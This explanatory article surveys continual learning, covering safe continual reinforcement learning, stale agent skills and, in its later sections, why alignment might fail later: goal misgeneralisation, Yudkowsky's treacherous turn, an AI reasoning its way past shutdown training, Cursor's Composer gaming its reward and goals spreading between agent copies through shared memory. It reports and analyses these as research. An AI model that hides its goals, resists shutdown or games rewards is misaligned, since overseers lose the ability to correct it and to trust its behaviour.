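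In the paper's experiments, simulated robots learned to walk or run while their body mass rose and fell in a noisy wave. This changed the dynamics, so the forecasts had to change as well. Agents that protected old knowledge, using EWC or fast and slow copies, did better than those that restored plasticity by resetting a layer or by continual backpropagation. Fast and slow copies of successor features worked best when the changes in mass were moderate or severe, while fast and slow copies of ordinary value estimates worked better when the changes were mild. Making the other networks larger didn't eliminate the difference in performance.

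Continual backpropagation had helped Dohare and colleagues' walking robot when friction changed abruptly, so the right remedy seems to depend on how conditions change. The method also did well when the mass drifted without a repeating pattern, so recurrence isn't the whole explanation. The paper measured performance but didn't test plasticity directly, and each result is an average of only five runs. The method works only with a basic form of gradient descent, and each extra copy adds computation that the agent can't run in parallel.

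### Keeping within safety limits while learning

The skills an agent forgets can include safety precautions. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can adapt to change, remember old tasks and respect a safety limit at the same time.

The experiments used three simulated environments. In the first, a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, with a change every million steps. It earns more reward for running faster but must stay below a speed limit. In the second, a four-legged robot loses two legs at a time under a similar limit. In the third, a robot arm closes a tap, presses a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with a mug of coffee in its way. Its safety cost rises the more it tips the mug.

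The researchers compared eight methods. Plain PPO has no protection against forgetting or unsafe behaviour. Two methods add EWC or replay to PPO to prevent forgetting. Three enforce safety limits. CPO restricts each update to strategies that should stay within the limit, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID use a penalty that they adjust during training. The last two methods are the researchers' own. Safe EWC uses PPO with EWC and subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC gives less protection to weights that were important in unsafe moments, so the agent can unlearn that behaviour more easily.

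In the table, forgetting is the drop in reward when a robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of what it had gained by learning.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah safety cost | Arm success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% |
| PPO with replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | Ran out of memory |
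| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% |

Coursey and colleagues see a basic conflict between staying safe and remembering. This is clearest with CPO, which kept HalfCheetah's safety cost low but forgot far more than any other method. With the arm, CPO's safety cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and jumped again when the button task returned. But CPPO-PID was almost as safe as CPO with HalfCheetah and forgot no more than plain PPO, so the conflict doesn't affect every safe method equally.

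Safe EWC had the lowest safety cost with both walking robots, and with HalfCheetah it also forgot less than any method except replay, which had learned little to begin with. With the arm, Safe EWC again forgot little and kept safety costs fairly low, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, so it had little to forget. An arm can avoid spilling coffee by staying well away from the mug, but it then closes few drawers.

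It is also unclear how much of this success comes from EWC. Adding only EWC to PPO made no difference to forgetting with HalfCheetah, and the four-legged robot had a higher safety cost with EWC than without it. Most of the improvement may come from subtracting the safety cost from the reward. Testing that change without EWC would have settled the question, but the researchers never did so.

Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the safety cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those for EWC with no safety penalty to the last digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. More likely, the recorded cost is a fixed number by the time training uses it, so changing the weights can't reduce it and it has no effect on gradient descent. Subtracting the same cost from the reward lowers the reward for unsafe actions, so the agent learns to avoid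 them.

The researchers supplied EWC with the start and end of each task, but a worn joint or a slow leak would come with no such signal. They also treated the limits as soft, so a violation only added to a running total. Some real limits, such as those on a rocket engine, allow no violations, and an agent that has to relearn caution after each change would break them before it had relearned it.

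## What happens when a language-model agent's stored skills go out of date?

Most language-model agents learn during use by storing text. Their weights stay fixed after release, so new experience can't overwrite old abilities as further training can. But the stored text can still go out of date.

The text takes several forms. An agent may keep notes from past tasks, such as a reminder that a supplier's website rejects orders after 5 p.m. Each of its tools comes with a description of what the tool does and which inputs it needs. The most elaborate form is the agent skill, a reusable procedure that the agent loads when a task needs it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes a typical skill as a folder containing a central guidance file and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The guidance file contains the workflow and the details that help the agent find the skill. According to *Authoring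 Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format and published it as an open specification, which several agent tools now support.

### One skill, before and after a release

Suppose an expert writes a skill for booking meetings through a company's calendar service. The skill lists the steps for finding a free slot and the fields to fill in, including one called "attendees". It also contains two rules that only an insider would know: meetings with the Tokyo office must start before 9 a.m. London time, and the room needs a separate booking.

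The skill works for months. Then a new version of the calendar renames the "attendees" field to "guests". The service still accepts the old field but ignores the names in it, as in the tests by Xu, Yin and colleagues. A week later, someone asks the agent to arrange a meeting with Tokyo. The agent follows every step of the skill, books the room for the right time and receives a confirmation, but nobody gets an invitation.

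*Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls this silent staleness. The agent can still find and load the skill, and nothing marks the outdated part. Only one line is wrong, so deleting the whole skill would also remove the Tokyo rule, which is still correct.

In *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?*, Rosie Yohannan (2026) describes a similar problem she found while checking the setup instructions for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. She had installed the company's plugin for her AI agent some time before. The agent selected the plugin as relevant and used it without being asked, then sent her to a web address that doesn't exist. CircleCI's command-line program, running in the same session, handled the step correctly by showing her a list of organisations to choose from. She noticed the error because she was checking each route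 into the product, whereas an ordinary user would have had only the dead link.

### What a stale skill costs

A stale skill can be worse for an agent than no skill. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared agents before and after their environment changed, using two models in four task settings. Skills that had been useful could lower performance by more than 10 percentage points compared with using no skill, or raise the cost of a task by nearly 40%. In other cases the agent still succeeded as often as before but the skill saved less work, a decline that a monitor tracking only success would miss.

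The damage depended on which details had gone out of date and how well the agent could correct for them using what it currently observed. In the calendar example, an agent that opens the finished event instead of trusting the confirmation can see that the guest list is empty and fix the problem.

Soatto's remedy, selective maintenance, repairs only the parts of a skill that a change has affected, and nobody has to tell the system what changed. Applied to the calendar skill, it might work like this:

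1. Replay: the system repeats checks saved from earlier successful runs, such as whether a new event lists the people invited. This requires no further calls to the language model.
2. Comparison: it looks at what differs from before and whether the difference conflicts with the skill. A new colour scheme doesn't, but an empty guest list does.
3. Repair: it changes the affected content, here the name of the field.
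4. Validation: it tests the update, and rebuilds the skill if a local repair isn't enough.

Maintaining the skill raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points and cut the number of steps by up to 37%, compared with continuing to use the stale skill. The 67-point gain is a best case, and the 10-point loss is measured against using no skill, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

Replaying old checks also doesn't reveal when a better method has become available. If the new calendar adds a button that books the room automatically, the old steps still pass, so the agent may go on booking rooms separately.

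### Can agents update skills after a release?

Sometimes the agent does know what changed, because developers publish a patch, an exact record of which lines of code they altered. Duan and colleagues tested whether agents can use a patch to update their skills. They took 105 releases from 57 public software projects, mostly AI tools, and prepared 1,158 skills for the older versions. Two models drafted the skills from the code, and an expert chose the better draft for each release, corrected it and checked it. The researchers then marked 12,217 lines in the skills that the patches proved obsolete, a median of 92 per release.

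Each agent received the old skills and the patch. Its score, called F1, combines recall, the share of stale lines it changed or removed, with precision, the share of its changes that were to stale lines:

F1 = 2 × stale lines changed / (all stale lines + all old lines changed)

Suppose 10 of a skill's 100 lines are stale. One agent makes few edits and misses most of the stale lines, while another rewrites much of the file:

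| | Old lines changed | Stale lines among them | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 5 | 4 | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| Sweeping agent | 25 | 9 | 90% | 36% | 51% |

The two agents' scores are almost equal, but the first leaves six wrong instructions in the skill and the second changes 16 lines that the patch did not require it to change. Duan and colleagues found both kinds of error among the six models they tested.

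| Model | F1 | Precision | Affected files found | Lines changed per stale line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.7% | 95% | 1.01 |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 72.4% | 95% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 55.7% | 93% | 2.84 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 47.0% | 71.6% | 74% | 0.60 |
| Doubao-Seed2-pro | 39.8% | 73.3% | 53% | 0.42 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 74.9% | 51% | 0.30 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, 74.6%, because it changed nearly three lines for every stale one. MiniMax-M2.5 was almost as precise as the best model but fixed only 22.6% of the stale lines. It reached the 50-turn limit in more than two thirds of its runs.

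Finding the right files is only part of the difficulty, because agents also have to work out which statements in a file the patch contradicts. On the 20 hardest releases, Duan and colleagues told the agents which files contained stale lines. The average score rose from 32.8% to 45.0%, but the best model still reached only 62.3%.

F1 counts a stale line as fixed once its original wording is gone, even if the replacement is wrong. Two AI judges therefore graded the finished skills separately, and they picked the same top three models. Both judges were also among the models being tested, but the GPT-5.4 judge ranked Claude Opus 4.6 above itself. Nobody tried the updated skills on real tasks, so it is unclear how much the remaining errors would matter. The researchers also chose releases known to make skills stale, so the results don't show how often releases do that. All six models are now well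 behind the best available.

An agent could avoid stale skills by studying the source code for every task. In a trial on ten of the projects, GPT-5.4 scored 5.9 out of 10 with neither skills nor source code, 8.7 with skills and 8.6 with source code. The source code approach used about five times as much text as the skills. Skills helped most on projects where the model did badly without them. An agent has little knowledge of its own to help it spot outdated instructions on those projects, so keeping skills up to date probably matters most there.

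### When the page changes under the skill

Agents that use websites face changes that no patch describes. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, separate three kinds according to the stage at which a skill can fail:

- Contextual shift changes where and when the skill applies. A new version of the site might move a function to another menu.
- Perceptual shift changes how the agent recognises what it needs. A button might keep its purpose but get a different label in the page's code.
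- Execution shift blocks an action while the agent is carrying it out, for example with a pop-up window.

They built 355 tasks on their own copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress, which people use to manage software projects, online shops and websites. Every task remained possible under all the conditions, with the same goal and the same test for success. Four existing methods learned skills on the original sites and then used them under each condition. Their average success rates were:

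| | Original site | New version or theme |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 46% | 36% |
| Perceptual shift | 41% | 29% |
| Execution shift | 22% | 15% |

Execution shift did the most damage, but much of that damage probably had little to do with stale skills. Two of the methods, ASI and WALT, called a stored skill only 0.16 and 0.09 times per task on average, so most of their steps didn't come from a skill. A pop-up also hinders an agent that has no skills, and the main comparison doesn't include such an agent.

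Execution shift shows a limit of skill maintenance, since editing a skill in advance can't remove pop-ups that appear at random. Chen and colleagues instead kept the skills unchanged and modified how the agent chose its next action. Their method proposes up to two actions, checks whether each is possible on the current page, and ranks them. Average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3% overall, and from 26.7% to 33.2% on the original site with pop-ups.

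They also proved a dynamic regret bound for an idealised version of the method. It grows with the number of episodes and the variation budget at the same rate as the basic bandit bound. The proof assumes that the agent knows the budget in advance and faces a limited set of situations, so the bound explains the design but doesn't guarantee performance on a real website.

### Adding tools can make an agent worse

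An agent's performance can fall even when every skill is still correct. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents as their harness grows, meaning everything around the model that it can use, including tools, skills and specialist helper agents. In 17 sequences covering 802 tasks, the benchmark adds new capabilities in stages and removes nothing. The model's weights don't change, and in the basic test the agent carries no memory from one stage to the next.

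Agents could still get worse at tasks they had solved before the additions. Adding helper agents caused the largest drop, 34.7%. New options can't make the best possible strategy worse, but the agent has to choose among more tools, find the right skill in a larger collection and decide when to hand work to a helper.

With skills, the main problem seems to be choosing the right one. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) separated two possible reasons that results get worse as a skill library grows, which are that the agent picks the wrong skill and that the model has more text to process. The effect of picking the wrong skill grew with the library, while the effect of the extra text was too small to distinguish from zero. A company that adds a second meeting skill for its sales team could therefore break ordinary bookings, even if the original skill is unchanged.

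Salesforce Research also let agents store what they learned as their harness grew. Methods that best preserved performance on old tasks often made agents worse at using new capabilities, and vice versa.

### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Within a year of the format's introduction, public repositories held millions of skill files, which makes it appealing to have models maintain them. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this without giving the models tasks to try or results to learn from. Six models each received expert-written skills with an instruction to find problems and improve them, and each kept rewriting its own version for thirty rounds. Agents built on the same models used the rewritten skills.

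The main test was SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and office work, each checked by a program. The average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Every model's pass rate ended up lower, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. In earlier tests with other agents, curated skills added 16.6 points on the same benchmark, so thirty rewrites may remove most of a skill's benefit.

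Guo and colleagues think the models replaced expert knowledge with what they would have written anyway. To test this, they asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They then split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and pieces of code, and counted how many of the ten contained each item. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items found in all ten remained, compared with 23.1% of those found in none.

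In the calendar skill, the instruction "find a time when everyone is free" would probably remain, because any model would write it, but the rule about Tokyo is the kind that disappears.

The loss of such items could still have been harmless, so the researchers put them back:

| Average pass rate | SkillsBench | Logic questions | Medical calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
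| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Lost items that no self-written skill contained, restored | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| Other lost items restored | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| No skill | Not tested | About 71% | 81.1% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that only the expert had supplied recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost, twice as much as restoring the other items. This is good evidence for the proposed cause, but even with every lost item restored, the agents remained 4.4 points below their original level, perhaps because of material the rewrites had added.

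Drawing attention to the expert's knowledge worked better than rewriting it. Guo and colleagues marked the items that none of the self-written skills contained and added a note telling the agent to follow the marked items closely. The average pass rate on SkillsBench was 4.8 points higher than with the unmarked original.

The environment never changed in these experiments, so the original skills were still up to date and the losses came from the maintenance. After an environment change, a rewrite might also remove some stale instructions. But without feedback, a model can't discover that a calendar field is now called "guests", and it might drop the Tokyo rule while trying to update the skill.

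### Maintenance with a test to pass

One safeguard is to keep an edit only if the agent still performs well with it. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose new skills as it repaired code, and tested each skill before storing it. The agent accumulated 63 skills over 27 task sequences, and the researchers never observed it accepting a harmful one.

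Small edits appear safer than complete rewrites. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) describes a system that edits only the part of a skill affected by a change, checks what depends on that part, and runs tests before adopting the result. Across four series of updates, it kept the skills in the expected state at all 64 points checked, compared with 56 for complete rewrites, and used 95.6% fewer tokens.

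These results are much better than the decline over thirty rounds, but they come from different tasks and skills, and the second comparison doesn't separate the benefit of small edits from the benefit of testing. A cleaner experiment would rewrite the same SkillsBench skills for thirty rounds and discard every version that failed a test.

A test can catch a missing rule only if it covers that rule. If every test of the calendar skill involves colleagues in London, a version without the Tokyo rule will pass. Guo and colleagues point out that ACE, a method that does use feedback, also lost detail when it rewrote its instructions, and switched to small additions instead. But additions can also accumulate. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act in the physical world, describes a skill for interpreting camera images that grew to 3,056 lines with 33 separate thresholds.

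The survey also describes ASPIRE, a system that checks each skill only once, when adding it to its library. Such a check can't detect later changes in the environment. Soatto's method avoids this problem by repeating old checks, though somebody still has to decide how often.

### Memory that helps some tasks and harms others

An agent's memory can gain plasticity while making its performance on other work less stable. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTCL* by giving agents two kinds of sequences of coding, research and language tasks. In controlled sequences, agents could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks, while in ordinary sequences earlier work was not guaranteed to be useful.

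On the controlled sequences, some memory designs clearly learned better than others. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, the gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. A design can therefore do well on a test that rewards reuse but do harm when the next task only resembles an earlier one. Shu and colleagues also built a memory that filters out unreliable experiences as it stores them, but they conclude that the field still needs designs that balance learning with stable reuse.

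Cheng and colleagues measured how mixing unrelated lessons affects a code-repair agent's performance. When the agent used one memory for all tasks, it scored about 0.008 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than an agent that never updated its memory. When it stored lessons separately for each type of task, it scored 0.055 higher than the agent that never updated, which suggests that the lessons were useful but had been applied to the wrong tasks.

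### Deciding when to use a skill

An agent can also learn whether a relevant skill is worth loading. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without a skill and used the results to decide when to load one. Their system, SkillApt, matched the 91.3% success rate of a language model that decided without such results, but it loaded a skill for only 26.3% of tasks, compared with 98.8% for the language model.

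Running each task with and without the skill matters because a skill can get credit for successes that would have happened anyway. In 240 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded both times in 204, only with the skill in 23, only without it in seven, and neither time in six. Counting only the runs with the skill would give 227 successes, though the skill made the difference in just 23 of them.

SkillApt's tests didn't include a changing environment, but comparing runs with and without a skill could also reveal that the skill is stale. After the calendar update, an agent with the skill would fail, while one without it might read the current documentation and send the invitations correctly. The saved pairs also go out of date, so the system would need to run some tasks both ways from time to time.

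A skill can also become unnecessary when a newer model can do the task without it. *Beyond Gain* (2026) warns against judging this only by how much the skill improves results. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without a skill, the improvement is zero and the skill's owner can delete it. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time either way, the improvement is also zero, but the task still needs a skill that works.

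## Why might alignment that holds early in an AI's development fail later?

When an outdated skill makes an agent book a meeting without inviting anybody, the agent is still trying to do what its user asked. An agent can also fail when its skills still work in new conditions, if it uses them to pursue something nobody asked for.

This is a failure of alignment, the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers or users intend. Developers usually judge alignment by watching how the system behaves. The argument that this could mislead them has four steps:

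1. Developers check the system's behaviour in early conditions, while it is weak or under test, and find it good.
2. Several different goals would all produce that behaviour in those conditions.
3. Later the system becomes more capable or its circumstances change, and those goals start to recommend different actions.
4. The goal that training actually produced then governs what the system does, and it may be the wrong one.

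Suppose a courier trains only with parcels for the town hall. The courier might learn "deliver to the address on the label" or "drive to the town hall", and every practice run would look perfect either way. When a parcel arrives for the hospital, the courier might get lost on the way, which is a failure of competence, or might drive quickly and safely to the town hall, which is competent driving towards the wrong goal. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralisation.

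Alignment can fail later even when all the training feedback is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent trained on labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict the correct label, or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both rules are optimal in training, and they give different answers only later, on inputs designed to fool the engineer.

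### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

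In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end. It had learned something like "move right", which had always led to the coin in training.

The reward was correct throughout. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which people give a system an imperfect stand-in for their intended goal.

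Langosco and colleagues also tested whether a failing agent had the wrong goal or was just incompetent. They compared two explanations of its behaviour, that it was pursuing a goal or that it was following a fixed rule with no goal. If the agent earned little reward and the first explanation fit better, they counted it as goal misgeneralisation. They could calculate the probabilities in a small grid world. An agent that reliably went to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck when it started from an unfamiliar square. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

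It was also hard to say exactly which wrong goal the CoinRun agent had, because two parts of its small network had learned different substitutes for the coin. One part predicted future reward, and it gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The other part chose actions. If it had learned the same goal, the agent would have stopped at the wall after the researchers made it passable, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there.

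An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the right goal as if it were the goal itself. In a maze with keys and chests, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

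In CoinRun, the agent did far better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it on about half of those levels, it loses only about 1% of the total reward, yet that was enough for training to change its behavior. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

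*CoinRun* (2023) trained the standard agent again, on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent collected it only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which collected it 55.50% of the time, and the difference may come only from better survival skills. A second agent, which kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there, generalised correctly.

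### Which goal does training produce?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) includes a theorem on when ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal. Suppose a perfect score on any level is 1, and only 1% of training levels distinguish the right goal from a substitute. An agent with the substitute goal loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, the agent may still have the substitute goal, even if nearly every level it meets after release distinguishes the two. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In the video game CoinRun, agents learned the right goal when only a slightly larger share of training levels distinguished the two goals.

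One proposed remedy for misgeneralisation is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. If a mouse in a maze ignores the cheese and runs to the corner where it usually is, the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the mouse follows it. An agent that gets within 0.01 of the best achievable result against a perfect adversary is also within 0.01 of the best score on any mix of the levels the adversary can choose. In grid-world experiments, current versions of this method misgeneralised less than ordinary training, though they sometimes still failed. The guarantee covers only situations the adversary can create, and it requires that developers can create the levels that expose the problem in training and reward the agent correctly in them.

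An agent's goals in unfamiliar situations may be partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. Most were trained on one target and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require the agents' preferences to be consistent in this way.

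Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the second target's other feature less. Reversing the order of training could therefore produce quite different preferences. These agents usually valued shape more than colour, whereas an agent in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes usually preferred a gem of the familiar colour to a line of the familiar shape. The substitute goal an agent learns seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

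Language models can show the same separation of ability from behaviour. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to imitate two characters. Alice answered science questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refused the same questions labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob did the reverse. Further training then rewarded correct answers to A questions only, and the model came to imitate Alice nearly all the time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the identical B questions.

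This can't be a loss of ability caused by harder questions, because the questions were the same. However, the researchers built in the two characters deliberately, and they say natural failures may look different. The experiment shows that rewarding good behaviour in one setting can make behaviour worse in another, but not how often this happens.

### Testing a weak system, running a strong one

In these experiments, somebody moved a coin or changed a label. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, was concerned with changes that come from the AI's own growth. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares the problem to drawing balls at random from a barrel. You can infer something about the next ball from the same barrel, but you have no guarantee about a ball from a different one. Similarly, testing an AI doesn't guarantee how the far more capable system it becomes will behave.

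The entry tells a deliberately oversimplified story in which the same decision-making process produces an AI's early good behaviour and a later disaster. Programmers want the AI to make people happy and train it to produce smiles. At first, it can make people smile only by doing its work well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to exclude that. Later it learns that giving people heroin would also count as making them happy. By now it can predict that the programmers would change its goal again if it tried this, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it.

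The story combines two kinds of failure, which differ in what the AI expects. In the table, "good" and "bad" mean that the expected outcome is better or worse, by people's real values, than never running the AI.

| | Programmers' early forecast | AI's early forecast | AI's later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| More options, more problems | Good | Good | Bad |
| Treacherous turn | Good | Bad | Bad |

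In the first kind, the AI picks whichever option scores highest on its own measure, without deceiving anyone. A wider choice brings in options that score well but do harm. One reason to expect this is statistical. Suppose the AI's score for each option is the option's real value plus an independent random error. Among ten options, the largest error will typically be about 1.5 times the usual size. Among a million, it will be nearly five times the usual size, and the option with the highest score tends to have a large error. The errors in a real system's goals may be smaller or less random than in this example.

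In a treacherous turn, the AI already knows that its goals differ from its programmers' goals and hides this until it is safe to act. A third class, "revving into the red", covers other ways that heavier computation can make a system go wrong. For example, an AI that starts to consider very improbable theories with enormous stakes might let them dominate its decisions.

The philosopher John Danaher objected that engineers can test an AI rigorously in a confined environment before releasing it. Yudkowsky compares this to asking someone for five dollars the day before you trust them with a deal that a con man could use to rob you. You would learn almost nothing, because an honest person and a con man would both hand over the money. Danaher worried that, on this view, no amount of evidence could show that an AI is safe. Yudkowsky accepts this for the short-term results of an AI's outward behaviour,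 but not for other evidence, such as records of its reasoning that would capture the first intention to hide something.

The comparison is convincing for a system that understands it is being tested and has goals that extend beyond the test. Whether a particular system meets both conditions is an empirical question. The CoinRun agent did not, and moving the coin immediately revealed its goal.

### Do capabilities generalise further than alignment?

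In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects some future AI to begin working well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its alignment fails to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The turn doesn't require the AI to redesign itself.

His explanation is that a system learns the same general lessons about thinking accurately and getting things done from many different tasks, so training keeps making it more competent. Nothing pushes its goals as strongly towards the ones its developers intended. Yudkowsky gives a related reason in a passage from *AGI Ruin* that *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and these errors correct the belief, but a system with the wrong goal gets no such correction as long as it behaves well in the cases that training covers.

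Soares adds that growing competence can undo earlier safety training. For example, developers might train an AI to let certain characters remove it from a video game, as practice for accepting shutdown. A more capable system may work out that being shut down would stop it from achieving its goals, whatever they are, which gives it a reason to override the habit.

His main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes, including hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't make it their overriding aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

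*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes the human case as a distribution shift that humans generated themselves, unlike an outside shift such as a colder climate. Humans produce new ideas, keep the ones that seem to work and build on them, so each round of progress opens up choices their ancestors never faced. An AI that could do this in every field would keep creating situations for itself that its developers hadn't tested.

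Several of the premises are empirical. Experiments like CoinRun support the claim that training can leave an agent with a substitute goal, at least in small systems. Claims about how suddenly an AI will become broadly competent, and whether developers can correct its values along the way, are forecasts. Soares says that seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn might change his mind, but he can't say which levels. He also says that a model's good answers to moral questions would be weak evidence either way. This leaves little early evidence that could persuade sceptics, as he concedes, or that could prove him wrong.

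Some researchers predict the opposite. Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope point out that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Most people don't know how to make a devastating new disease, but they firmly oppose anyone making one. If training can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody yet knows how to do, and the AI can ask when it is unsure. The CoinRun experiment can't settle this because its agent had no general knowledge of what people want, whereas a language model learns a great deal about human preferences from text.

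Optimists and pessimists partly assume different kinds of AI. The optimistic case is strongest when people stay involved and can react to each new discovery. The pessimistic case concerns an AI that works unsupervised for long periods and changes how it understands the world, perhaps including what it takes "helpful" or "obedient" to mean.

Evolution is also a weak guide to the details, as critics on both sides point out. Developers can inspect a system and intervene, which evolution never did. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* therefore describes a designer who gives early humans sensible drives, tests them in prehistoric Africa and returns 100,000 years later. Ice cream and video games would surprise her, but she might not be disappointed, since people still have children and haven't died out. The thought experiment suggests that an AI's later behavior would likely surprise its developers,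 but it doesn't show how bad that would be.

### Goals that change after release

The arguments so far apply even if the AI's goal stays fixed and new conditions reveal it. Continual learning could also change the goal itself. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen to language-model agents.

One reason is pressure from the agent's work. Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove those that reward bad behaviour. If an agent keeps learning on the job, the job effectively becomes a new training phase that rewards success at the job. The essay compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. In a small example, Cursor's Composer learned to game its reward during live training.

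The agent might also learn to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, a process Richard Ngo describes in *Value systematization*. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with moral intuitions much like everyone else's and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, a goal that fits many of those intuitions and overrides others.

The new values could be better or worse than the original ones. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what people would have wanted on reflection, while one that values curiosity and access to more tools might come to value power. Ngo describes a balance between simplicity and what he calls conservatism, the tendency to keep existing values. He expects early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, which is a reason to doubt the most extreme outcomes.

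He also describes an opposite process, value concretisation. If an AI values acquiring resources in general but trains only where money is the resource, the broader value may shrink to acquiring money. A hidden bad goal that rarely affects what the AI does might disappear in the same way.

Ngo thinks ordinary training could produce such changes by gradually adjusting the model's weights, but an agent might also revise its values by reflecting on them. According to the continual-learning essay, reflection will probably be the trigger. An agent might reflect because its goals conflict, as when being helpful would cause harm, because it faces a case on which human preferences are unclear, or because its developers encourage it. Anthropic, for example, says in the published constitution for its Claude models that it hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them. Until recently, a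 model lost its conclusions when the conversation ended, but an agent with lasting memory can keep them. Other researchers disagree about how much reflection to expect, as the essay acknowledges, and most of its examples of changed values are human ones.

The third route is the spread of goals between copies of an agent. Agents that learn as they work may share a memory, much as several coding agents can already read the same instruction file, so one agent's new goal could reach the others directly. The essay draws on an argument by Alex Mallen that this favours goals that involve lasting influence, because only an agent that wants to influence later copies has a reason to leave notes that would change their values. The goals most likely to spread may therefore be among the more dangerous ones.

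These mechanisms could reinforce one another. For example, an agent might pick up a bad habit while working, turn it into a general aim and pass that aim on. The essay presents these mechanisms as plausible. Measurements of goal drift in running agents are separate evidence.

### What a test before release can cover

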